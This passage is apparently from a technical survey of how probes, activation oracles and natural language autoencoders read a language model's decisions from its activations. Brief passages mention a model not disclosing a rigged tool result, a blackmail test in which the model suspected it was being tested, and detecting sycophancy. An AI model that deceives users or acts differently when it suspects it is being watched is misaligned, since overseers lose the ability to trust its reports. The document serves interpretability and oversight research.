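A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech but also 92.8% on the random labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 4.5 points. A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech but only 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points.

Selectivity can also change where information seems to be. Linear probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer may rely more on recognizing individual words, which are easier to identify there. Their higher accuracy therefore may not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. A difference in accuracy between two token positions could have a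 similar explanation.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language because it gives each word only one random label, while a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe did well on the control task, although other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper concludes that the model's activations may help with random labels too, so a high control score isn't entirely due to the probe. Instead of accuracy, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, counting the description of the probe in the total length. This measure was more stable than accuracy when the probe's settings changed.

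Hewitt and Liang's labels follow a rule that a probe can memorize and apply to new sentences. Boppana and colleagues instead gave their attention probe random letters as labels, with no rule to memorize, so these labels mainly reveal mistakes in the evaluation, such as test questions that also appear in the training data.

Randomizing the letters can't reveal confounds, because it breaks the letters' link with topic and trace length as well as with the model's belief. A probe that reads only the topic would beat chance on the real labels but not on the random ones, so its selectivity would be positive. If a confound can also produce high selectivity, then *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target.

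A better control for reasoning traces would use an answer that is equally hard to compute but that the model has no reason to work out. In the train example, the researcher could train the same kind of probe to predict when a train would have to leave to arrive at 14:50 after an 85-minute trip. Computing that time, 13:25, takes about as much arithmetic as computing the 16:15 arrival. If the two probes work equally well on the question's activations, they are probably doing the arithmetic themselves. If only the 16:15 probe works, the model has more likely computed the arrival time.

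### Choosing a probe for the question

Ivanova and colleagues argue that there is no single best kind of probe, because the right design depends on what the researcher wants to learn. They also consider encoders, which work in the opposite direction to decoders and predict the activations from features such as the answer. They distinguish five goals, which the right-hand column applies to reasoning traces:

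| Goal | Suitable probe | Example for a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether a feature is predictable | A decoder of any complexity | Can a monitor predict C by token 14? |
| Compare sets of features | Usually an encoder | Do the activations reflect the final answer more than the next word? |
| Guide an intervention | Either, of any complexity | Which part of the activation should a researcher change to test whether C matters? |
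| Test whether the system could easily use a feature | A decoder that imitates the system's own readout | Could an attention head extract C from token 14? |
| Find structure in the activations | Either, as simple as possible | Does each option have its own direction? |

An attention probe over the full prefix suits a monitor, but testing whether the model could use C at token 14 requires a decoder limited to that token and to operations the model could perform. Ivanova and colleagues warn that linear probes don't always imitate those operations faithfully, because most of the steps between layers in a language model are nonlinear. They also note that nobody has systematically shown that simpler probes are better at finding the features a model uses.

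Encoders, which reconstruct activations from features, are useful when several features can be read from the same activation. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), decoders identified the speaker from a speech model's activations with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these scores don't show how much each feature contributes to the activations. The researchers used encoders to measure this. They also point out that a decoder for grammatical categories may succeed by recognizing the word itself. When a probe reads C at token 17 of the train example, the result is similarly ambiguous, because the next word the model writes is "C".

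## Is the decoder reading the decision or the words about to be written?

When a trace compares several options by name, the activation just before each name has to contain whatever the model needs to write it. In the train example, the model writes "B" at token 2, so the activation at token 1 has to favour "B" as the next word, even if the model never treated B as a likely answer. The option about to appear is called the imminent mention. At token 17, the imminent mention is also the final answer, so a probe that succeeds there could be reading either the decision or the upcoming word.

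Neuroscientists have a similar problem when people report a choice by pressing a button, because activity that predicts the choice may come from preparing the finger movement. Quinn, Sandhaeger and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract choice representations during stable choice-response associations*, asked 16 people whether a pattern of dots was moving up or down, and varied which button meant "up" between blocks of trials. This let the researchers separate the choice from the button press in MEG recordings. They found information about both, in largely different patterns of activity.

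Han and colleagues separate the two in language models by choosing positions like token 1, where the imminent mention and the final answer differ.

### Two targets at one position

Han and colleagues' main task, DecisionDepth, is a set of synthetic puzzles in which the model must, for example, follow a chain of rules to the right candidate. Each candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and in a random slot, so surface cues don't reveal the answer. They gave the puzzles to Qwen3.5-4B and to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They switched off Qwen's separate thinking mode and had both models write out their working as ordinary text. They kept only traces that ended on the correct answer.

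In each trace they looked for the first mention of a wrong candidate, provided that the model hadn't yet named the right one, and took the activation at the token just before it. They then trained the same small decoder twice on these activations, once to predict the candidate about to appear and once to predict the final answer. Its score for candidate k is

> scoreₖ = (U x) · (V aₖ)

where x is the activation at the chosen token and aₖ is an activation the same model produces for the candidate's name. U and V are learned tables that reduce each of these to four numbers. For Qwen3.5-4B the decoder has only 20,480 weights, so it has little room to solve the puzzle itself.

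The two targets need different chance levels. With K candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The imminent mention is always a wrong candidate at these positions, so a decoder that had learned only to avoid the right one would be correct 1/(K − 1) of the time. Han and colleagues subtract the appropriate chance level from each accuracy and define

> emission gap = [accuracy on next mention − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on final answer − average of 1/K]

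For Qwen3.5-4B this gives

> (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 = 0.697

The reported value is 0.696, with a 95% interval from 0.648 to 0.744. The published accuracies and gaps are medians over three training runs, so they needn't match exactly.

| Model and task | Traces | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 0.696 |
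| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 379 | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 0.511 |

The last row comes from a public set of logic puzzles and is weaker evidence. The model named a wrong candidate before the right one in only 61 traces, so Han and colleagues instead used a larger set of traces in which the model may already have named the answer.

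Even the small excess in final-answer accuracy on DecisionDepth may not come from information about the answer. The final answer is never the next mention at these positions, so a decoder could recognise the next mention, rule it out and guess among the rest. This strategy would be right 23.4% of the time for Qwen and 24.4% for Llama, slightly more often than the final-answer decoders were.

Han and colleagues also tracked the final answer through Qwen's traces. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appears in the conclusion, the decoder's accuracy was 18.2%, about chance. It rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. That fall would be expected if the decoder were reading a signal that helps to produce the word, but odd if it were reading a settled belief.

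These results come from the model's last layer, where a strong signal for the next word is unsurprising. *Future Lens* (2023) found that the next token was most readable at the last layer, while its best decoder for later tokens did better on middle layers. So Han and colleagues repeated the test at four earlier layers of Qwen3.5-4B. At layer 16, the decoder could read neither the next mention nor the final answer. At layers 20, 24 and 28, it identified the next mention at least 90% of the time but the final answer at most 21.2% of the time. The pattern therefore isn't confined to the last layer.

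### Could the decoder have missed the final answer?

A low score could mean that the decoder isn't sensitive enough. To test this, Han and colleagues planted an answer in the activations. They added the right candidate's activation aₖ, at three strengths, to the activation at each chosen token and retrained the decoder.

| Strength of planted answer | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 97.5% | 86.7% |
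| One tenth | 31.7% | 28.9% |
| 0.03 | 24.9% | 21.7% |
| Nothing planted | 22.1% | 24.0% |

If the models represent their answer in the same direction as the planted one, the signal in both models is weaker than a tenth of the full dose. Qwen's score is also below the score for the smallest dose, but the difference is about ten traces out of 353, which is weak evidence for a tighter bound.

The test doesn't rule out an answer stored in some other form. In the train example, a model might have worked out 16:15 without yet matching it to option C. On the Logical Deduction puzzles, the decoder couldn't detect even a one-tenth dose, so its failure to find the final answer is much weaker evidence that the answer was absent.

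Llama may well also still be solving the puzzle when it names its first wrong candidate, so there may be no answer yet for a decoder to find. Its accuracy on DecisionDepth was 17.8% without written working, no better than guessing, and 51.1% with it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* describes a similar case in which a model counts digits to decide whether a total is odd or even. The probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 just before the last count and 0.97 just after it. DecisionDepth therefore shows that a decoder can read which candidate the model will mention next when the model has probably not decided anything. It doesn't show which signal would be stronger once the model had decided.

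Han and colleagues also looked for earlier decisions by training four decoders of increasing size, the largest with 6.3 million weights, on activations from before the model began reasoning through each DecisionDepth puzzle. The larger decoders only memorised the training puzzles. Accuracy on those puzzles rose from 30.0% to 95.9% as the decoders grew, but accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, around chance.

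On MMLU, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the final answer 26.6% of the time, compared with 27.6% for always choosing the most common option. The same probe recovered an answer planted at one-tenth strength 88.2% of the time. By contrast, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that simple probes could read the final answer before the trace, and that steering along the probes' directions changed it. Han and colleagues don't claim to contradict earlier findings of this kind, because a null result from one probe at one layer, under one prompt, can't rule out that the answer is readable in another way.

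### A setting where the final answer wins

Han and colleagues also found the opposite pattern, in a test whose rules they fixed before generating the data. They gave MMLU questions to Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on, and trained attention probes of the kind Boppana and colleagues used. Several things changed at once:

| | DecisionDepth | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
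| Tokens the decoder sees | One | All tokens so far, except the first |
| Positions tested | Just before the first wrong candidate | Wherever the next option mentioned differs from the final answer |
| Distance to the next mention | Immediate | Up to 64 tokens |
| Traces kept | Correct only | Correct and incorrect |

At layer 22, across 467 questions, the probe for the next mention was 23.0 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter. The probe for the final answer was 62.8 points more accurate than that baseline. The results at layer 31 were similar, with gains of 17.3 points for the next mention and 57.6 for the final answer. Han and colleagues also report each layer-22 gain as a share of the largest possible gain, which implies accuracies of about 52% for the next mention and 90% for the final answer.

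The final-answer probe can't have been detecting which option would be mentioned next, because at every position tested that option differed from the final answer, so a probe that followed it would always have been wrong. The probe also wasn't just repeating the most recently mentioned option, which would have beaten the constant guess by only 17.5 points.

The decoder also worked before the model had mentioned any option, beating the constant guess by 40.2 points. But mentions helped. In the 242 questions with test positions both before and after the first mention of the final answer, accuracy rose from 73.1% before the mention to 90.0% after it.

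The evidence here suggests that the probe isn't solving the question on its own, a possibility raised in the previous section. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

Part of the reversal probably arises because the next mention is harder to predict than the final answer. The next mention could be 64 tokens away, and language models' activations usually reveal little about words that far ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes to predict upcoming tokens in general text. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. The next mention also keeps changing during a trace, while the final answer stays the same. Even if we knew the best single letter to guess for each question, we would predict the next mention correctly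 only 57.7% of the time.

A harder target can't explain why the final answer was so easy to read. The simplest explanation is that many MMLU questions test recall, so the model may favour an answer before it writes anything, whereas DecisionDepth has to be worked through. An exploratory run with Qwen3.5-4B offers some support. The model's activations had revealed mainly the next mention on DecisionDepth, but they too revealed the final answer more strongly on MMLU, by 35.6 points at layer 19, so a difference between models is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the decoder and the positions changed along with the task, and Han and colleagues say they can't identify which change reversed the result.

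### Probes that did not learn

To find out, Han and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both tasks with the same full-prefix attention probe. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next mention didn't train properly. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 reduced their error on the training data. For Qwen3-8B, one probe at each of the two layers ended training with a higher error than it started with, and the rest stayed close to the error of uniform guessing. Han and colleagues therefore computed no accuracies for these cases.

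If they had, the scores would probably have made the next mention look unreadable, even though a much smaller decoder had identified it 96.6% of the time on the same kind of puzzle. The two tests aren't directly comparable because they used different positions and thinking modes. Still, the difference in results is a good reason to check that a probe has learned its target before concluding that the information is missing.

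Han and colleagues also failed to reproduce early decoding on MMLU-Redux with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1. Their attention probe used a window of 64 tokens instead of the full prefix. A quarter of the way through the trace, it predicted the final letter correctly 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. By the end of the trace, it was correct 91.5% of the time. For the same model, Boppana and colleagues report an average of 64.46% over all positions with a full-prefix probe.

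The short window is a likely reason for the difference, but Han and colleagues also lost 330 of their 1,000 questions because the model gave no final letter within 4,096 tokens, which could contribute. If the window is the reason, the answer may be readable from the question and the early trace but not from the 64 most recent tokens. That would fit a model that stores its answer at earlier positions and attends to it when needed. Running both probes on the same traces would test this, but Han and colleagues list this test among the controls they have not yet run.

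This model also seemed to show the imminent-mention pattern. Just before the model first mentioned an option other than its final answer, the probe identified that option 79.4% of the time and the final answer 30.3% of the time. But the control, a probe trained on shuffled next-mention labels, scored 42.6%, above the 33.3% expected by chance. Models tend to discuss options in order, so some letters are more likely to come next than others. Han and colleagues had decided in advance to disqualify any result whose control failed, so they don't count this one as a replication.

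### Swapping the activation before a mention

Han and colleagues also tried changing the signal for the next mention, to test whether the model uses it. They first pushed activations in the direction the decoder associated with another candidate. As a check, they did the same where the model writes its final answer, which should have changed that answer. The answer changed in none of 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion from the method.

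They then tried a cruder intervention, which they label exploratory. At a point where Qwen3.5-4B was about to mention candidate B, they replaced the whole layer-20 activation with the one from just before a mention of candidate D elsewhere in the same trace, then let the model continue.

| Replacement activation | Next mention becomes D | Next mention is still B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 99.8% |
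| From just before D | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| From a random position in the trace | 8.6% | 52.4% |
| From before another mention of B | 0.6% | 98.2% |

Adding random noise of the same size also left B in place, in 99.0% of cases. So the effect depends on which candidate the new activation was about to produce, not on the disturbance itself.

The final answer differed in 0.5% of swapped traces and 0.3% of untouched ones, or about two traces versus one out of 397. So the model could write a different candidate next and still reach the same conclusion.

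Han and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. The full activation just before a name has to contain what the later layers need to write that name, so transplanting it should change the next word. The experiment doesn't isolate a variable for the next mention, let alone one for the decision. They also didn't decide in advance how small a change in the final answer would count as no effect. The model could still read the puzzle after the swap, so it may have worked out the right answer again whatever the swapped activation contained.

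Ma and Rui ran a similar swap on rhyming couplets and found a difference between models that decoding alone would not have shown. In the largest model of each of three families, probes at the end of the first line could predict the word that would end the second. But replacing the activation at the line break redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other two models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

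### What changes for earlier results

A probe that succeeds only in the last few tokens before the answer may be detecting the word about to be written rather than the decision. Late jumps in accuracy are therefore the most vulnerable to this confound. In the small experiment on Gemma-3 27B, linear classifiers succeeded only near the end of the trace. The model may have reached its answer earlier, in a form the classifiers couldn't detect until it was about to write the answer letter.

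The concern that a probe is reading upcoming words applies much less to early decoding. On one history question, Boppana and colleagues' probe gave option B a confidence of over 90% from the start, and this did not change while DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times. A probe that tracked the next option to be mentioned would have moved from option to option. The results on Qwen3-8B also show that a full-prefix probe can read the final answer when a different option is coming next. Han and colleagues accept that their findings and the early-decoding results can both be right, but they object to inferring "the model has decided" from "the probe predicts the answer", including in their own Qwen3-8B result.

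Forced answering has a related weakness, because a model interrupted mid-calculation may give the quantity it was working on. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* cut traces short while a 7-billion-parameter model was adding four- and six-digit numbers. The model could often give the right sum before it began its working, but accuracy fell sharply once the working started and recovered only near the end. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of traces in any condition had reached a point after which every forced answer was correct. The study suggests that a partial sum can make the model more likely to output an intermediate number, even while its activations still contain the information needed for the final answer.

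Scalena and colleagues partly address this problem by labelling confident forced answers as "mid-guesses" when they differ from the model's final answer. Some mid-guesses may be options under discussion that the model never believed. The commitment boundary is harder to explain this way, because confidence stayed high through every later sentence, including many in which the model rechecked its work.

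A researcher who finds that a probe can read C at some token can easily test for this by training the same decoder to predict the next option mentioned, then comparing the two probes at positions where that option differs from the final answer. If the final answer is still readable there, the next mention can't explain the result, although the probe may still have picked up the answer from an earlier token. Han and colleagues tested only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown how much upcoming mentions contribute to probe scores on a model as large as DeepSeek-R1.

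## Can decoders that answer in words locate a belief?

A probe can only choose among the labels its designers gave it, so when it outputs the answer C, that doesn't show whether the model has decided on C or is only about to mention it. A researcher could try asking a decoder that answers in words which is true. Activation oracles answer questions about activations, while natural language autoencoders describe an activation without being asked a question. Both are language models, so they can express far more than a probe, but they can also make things up.

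### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations from a target model, the one under study. Each oracle starts as a copy of its target. Its prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question. For the train example, it might be:

> Layer 18: ? ? ? Which option will the model choose?

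While the oracle processes this prompt, the researcher adds the target's activations to the oracle's own at the three placeholders, after the oracle's second layer:

> new hᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ × vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here hᵢ is the oracle's activation at placeholder i, vᵢ is the activation from the target, and the bars mean length. The formula keeps the direction of vᵢ but rescales its length to match the oracle's activation. The oracle then writes its answer as any language model would.

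The researcher decides how many activations to supply, so the same oracle can read a single position or pool several, and its training covers both. In about 600,000 of the million training examples, the oracle had to write the words just before or just after the supplied activations. Half of these examples supplied one activation and the rest supplied up to 50 in a row. In another 336,000, the oracle had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive, and in 64,000 it had to answer questions about instructions the target had received.

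### More tokens give better answers

Karvonen and colleagues compared supplying every token of a prompt with supplying the one token where they expected the information to be. They used four tests, in which the oracle had to:

- name a secret word that the target would hint at but never say (a game called Taboo)
- give the gender that the target assumed its user to have
- repeat an instruction that the target had received in coded form
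- recall facts about fictional people.

The full sequence did better on every test except Taboo, where the token that opens the target's reply did noticeably better by itself. On the gender test, the last ten tokens scored 99.5%, slightly better than the full sequence's 97.0%.

These results provide little evidence about where a belief forms in a trace. Except for the coded instruction, the targets had learned the secrets in training, before they processed the prompt. The Taboo result does show that giving an oracle more activations can make its answers less accurate, so a wrong answer from a long stretch of tokens doesn't mean that none of their activations contains the information.

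Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, ran a test much closer to the problem of locating a belief. Reasoning models often backtrack, writing something like "Wait" and revising what they have just done. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack and graded the answers out of 5. The oracle averaged 1.26 from the final token's activation alone and 2.10 from the activations of the last 50 tokens. As a text-only baseline, they asked Qwen3-8B itself the same question, giving it the full text so far. The oracle matched this baseline with about 20 tokens' activations and beat it with 50.

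Bauer and colleagues think the reason for backtracking is spread across tens of tokens of internal computation. If so, an investigator who reads only a single position will miss most of it. But each extra activation could also let the oracle recover a few more words of the trace, and a coming correction is easier to explain from 50 words than from one. Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles' answers contain fewer invented details as the number of activations grows, which fits either explanation.

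The oracle beat the text-only baseline, Qwen3-8B, even though Qwen3-8B had all the text. This seems to favour the first explanation, but the oracle's training could also explain the result, because Qwen3-8B hadn't been through it. A fairer baseline would have the same training but read text where the oracle reads activations. Bauer and colleagues trained such a model early in their project, and it did about as well as the oracle, but they are too unsure of this result to offer it as strong evidence.

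Another way to separate the explanations would be to give the oracle the final activation and the text of the previous 49 tokens. If this worked as well as giving it all 50 activations, the first 49 activations would add little beyond the text of their tokens.

### Recovering the text instead of the model's state

Text inversion is when an oracle reconstructs the nearby text from activations and answers from that text. Oracles are especially prone to it because most of their training examples reward it. To reduce this risk, Karvonen and colleagues used more single-token examples in the yes-or-no training, because an oracle given a whole sequence can answer many yes-or-no questions by text inversion.

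A simple probe is unlikely to do the model's calculation itself, but an oracle could, because it is usually about as capable as the model it reads. In the train example, it might recover "14:50" and "85 minutes" from the activations at token 8 and work out C six tokens before the model does.

In a similar case, a researcher gave an oracle for Qwen3-8B the activations from the text of some mathematics problems. The oracle reliably wrote convincing solutions that ended in the right answer, and seemed to do so just as often when Qwen3-8B had got the problem badly wrong.

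Oracles can do more than text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on facts about fictional people that were stored only in the target model's weights, using prompts that contained only a name. Oracles for the open models recovered about 14% of the facts, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training.

### The same tokens in a different situation

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested for text inversion by holding the tokens fixed and changing what the model knew. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete problem and one missing a fact needed to solve it. In one pair, the complete problem gave the length and width of a swimming pool, while the other gave only its floor area. From Qwen3-32B's traces on these problems, they collected 54 phrases that don't reveal whether anything is missing, such as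 "That means we only need to". They then asked the oracle whether the model lacked information.

| Problem | Phrase the oracle reads | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the trace on the complete problem | 57% |

The first and third rows have identical phrases but different problems, and the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. The second and third rows have the same problem but different phrases, and the rate fell by 21 percentage points. So the oracle's answers depended much more on the words in the phrase than on what the model could read in the problem. The oracle named the missing fact at most once.

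This is good evidence against that oracle, but it doesn't establish whether the activations were informative. A model might not represent a gap in the problem while writing "That means we only need to". A probe trained to separate the first and third conditions would help determine whether the oracle was poor or the tokens were poorly chosen.

A yes-or-no classification can also hide a change in the oracle's confidence. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On one test of sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to please the user, an oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. They argue that this bias toward "No" accounts for much of the near-chance performance that Jakkli and colleagues reported.

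That explanation can't be complete, because Jakkli and colleagues' sycophancy scores were already AUCs. Their oracle scored 0.60 when given the model's full reply, and 0.55 when given only the tokens just before the reply and asked to predict whether the model would answer A or B. The second task is close to reading a belief at a known position, and the oracle did barely better than guessing. The set had only 20 prompts, though, so both scores are imprecise. The oracle did no better at predicting the results of arithmetic problems that the model solved without writing out its steps. It answered 10 for problems whose answers ranged from −8,369 to 2,408.

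Bauer and colleagues included an identical-token test in AObench, their benchmark for oracles. They report a significant improvement on it after training oracles on traces written by the target, supplying activations from five neighbouring layers, and adding questions about what comes later in a trace that are hard to answer from the earlier text. So better training can reduce the problem. But when they trained oracles specifically on the reasoning-trace tasks built by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, the oracles matched linear probes and never clearly beat them.

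### Editing the reasoning before the probed tokens

Jakkli and colleagues also edited traces in which the oracle had correctly explained why the model was about to backtrack. They put a different mistake into the earlier reasoning without changing the tokens that the oracle read. In 15 edited traces, the oracle switched to the correct new explanation eight times, repeated its old explanation five times, and switched to a wrong one twice.

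In all eight correct cases, the oracle repeated a word from just before the tokens it was reading. In one trace, the model checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the oracle mentioned algebraic identities. In the edited version, the model checked only the last digit. The oracle answered that the model was unsure of the result beyond the last digit, but "units digit" appeared in the text immediately before the tokens it was reading.

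The reason for backtracking will often be in the last few words, so a perfect oracle might give similar answers. But the eight cases show that the oracle's answers reflected text outside the tokens it read. A researcher who supplies one or two activations therefore can't assume that the answer describes the model's state at those positions, because it may describe a phrase several tokens earlier.

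Oracles have also beaten language models that read only text. In a 15-question multiple-choice test about why the model was changing course, the oracle was right 66% of the time and the text-only model 47%, or about ten correct answers against seven. But the text-only model saw only the tokens at the turn, such as a full stop and "Wait", so the oracle could have won by recovering earlier words. The oracle also did better at predicting the preceding tokens, with an F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.45 against 0.20, but that task was itself a test of recovering text.

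The best evidence that oracles use more than the text comes from a test in which Jakkli and colleagues pushed the target model's activations slightly towards the concept of a pirate. The target's reply still looked ordinary, and a language model reading it detected no change, but the oracle described the target as contemplating "the mysteries of the sea". Because the researchers added the concept themselves, the test doesn't show whether an oracle can find a belief that a model reaches by reasoning.

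### From one activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a decoder that always reads exactly one activation. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a token and writes a description z, and the reconstructor reads only z and tries to produce h again. Training reduces the average squared error:

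> loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. To measure success, the researchers compare this loss with the error from always guessing the mean activation:

> variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − mean‖²)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the mean. Both models first learn from short summaries of texts written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, raising the final score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

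Each description comes from one token at one layer, so the decoder itself doesn't pool information across tokens. It also isn't given a question that could suggest an answer. It could still be reconstructing the input text (text inversion), and some descriptions do quote sentences from the context. They can't reproduce all of it, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training contexts are longer.

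In several cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues draw conclusions about particular tokens. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the decoder's description of the activation already mentioned "rabbit". They then changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and shifted the model's activation at that token along the difference between the two. This changed the rhyme about half the time. They suggest the intervention may have failed in the other cases because the plan matters more at another layer, is spread across tokens, or was poorly reconstructed.

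In another case, a user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think Claude was noticing the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive.

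Conclusions like this matter in practice. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. But the conclusion about deception relies on deception being absent from earlier descriptions, and the autoencoder can miss thoughts that the model is writing down. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. The descriptions mentioned this suspicion less often than the text did, and even those from tokens next to the written statement left it out. The absence of deception from a description is therefore weak evidence that the thought came later.

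### Checking a description against its neighbours

The verbalizer's descriptions also contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than claims about its details. They also ran the autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text. Claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true, so they trust those claims more.

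That rule is sensible for an auditor, but it makes a belief harder to locate. If C were readable only at token 14, a correct description of that token would look like a one-off error. If C stayed readable from token 14 onwards, repetition would confirm that the model had reached C but would help less in deciding between tokens 13, 14 and 15. Requiring neighbouring tokens to agree in effect turns a decoder that reads a single position into one that reads a window of positions.

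One can also check a claim without using other tokens, by deleting it from the description and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were too noisy for the test to be reliable.

Compute also limits how finely anyone can search. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

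### Mathematics without written working

An evaluation of publicly released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B avoids the problem of choosing which token position to read. The models had to answer about 900 school-level competition problems immediately, with no written working. The evaluators then read the autoencoders' descriptions of the activation at the last token before the answer, where any hidden reasoning should be most likely to appear.

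The evaluators first checked whether the reconstructions were accurate enough to capture details of a problem. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average activation across all the problems was closer to the original activations than the autoencoder's reconstructions were. They also varied the price in a question about how many cans of soup a dollar will buy. Across these versions, the average was more accurate than the reconstructions from all three autoencoders, although Gemma's still captured some of the differences. An autoencoder can convey a detail smaller than its average error, but in that case its low loss isn't evidence that it did.

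The evaluators also tested whether the descriptions might be guesses based on the problem. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent descriptions from the problem statement alone. A single invented description usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten was as good. The verbalizer could therefore be recovering the problem from the activation and making up plausible working.

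On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma and Llama each gave 45 correct answers. The evaluators recorded whether each description mentioned the model's answer and whether it singled that answer out from the other numbers.

| Model's answer | Gemma: mentioned | Gemma: singled out | Llama: mentioned | Llama: singled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84% | 42% | 78% | 44% |
| Wrong | 47% | 0% | 38% | 10% |

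Descriptions rarely resembled a line of reasoning. For both models, 16% of the descriptions before correct answers did, compared with one of 78 before Gemma's wrong answers and none before Llama's.

A decoder that reads beliefs should be able to read wrong ones. The attention probe that Han and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B gave the model's wrong answers about 80% of the time. We would expect the much lower scores here if the verbalizer partly solved the easier problems itself.

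But the model may also have been less settled when it was about to be wrong. The autoencoders read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, where the answer may not be fixed yet. In a small follow-up on Gemma, linear probes at the last layer predicted the first token of the answer about 80% of the time, but at the autoencoder's layer they did no better than always guessing "1". So a description that lists several candidates could be accurate, and the answer might form at the same token in a later layer.

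### Scores and word lists instead of sentences

Some of these problems come from asking for free text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) gave four oracles the last ten activations of a prompt and asked them for a secret word. The oracles were right on 17% to 65% of samples. The confidence numbers they reported were not useful, and one oracle reported 100% for both a right and a wrong answer. How often an oracle repeated the same word over 20 attempts was a much better guide to whether its answer was right.

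Accuracy rose for every oracle, and more than doubled for at least one, when the researchers scored each of 20 candidate words directly. Multiple-choice questions come with such a list, so a researcher could score A, B, C and D at each token of a trace and plot the results, as with a probe but without labelled traces to train on. Any onset found this way would still depend on which layer the activations came from. One of Torrielli and colleagues' oracles was right 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through the target model's layers, but only 6% of the time with activations from halfway.

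Researchers at Anthropic have also developed a way to read words from a single activation without a second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer, it estimates how a small change to an activation at position t affects the last-layer activation at t and at every later position t′, and averages the results over 1,000 prompts:

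> J = average of ∂(last-layer activation at t′) / ∂(activation at t)
>
> word scores = softmax(U · norm(J xₜ))

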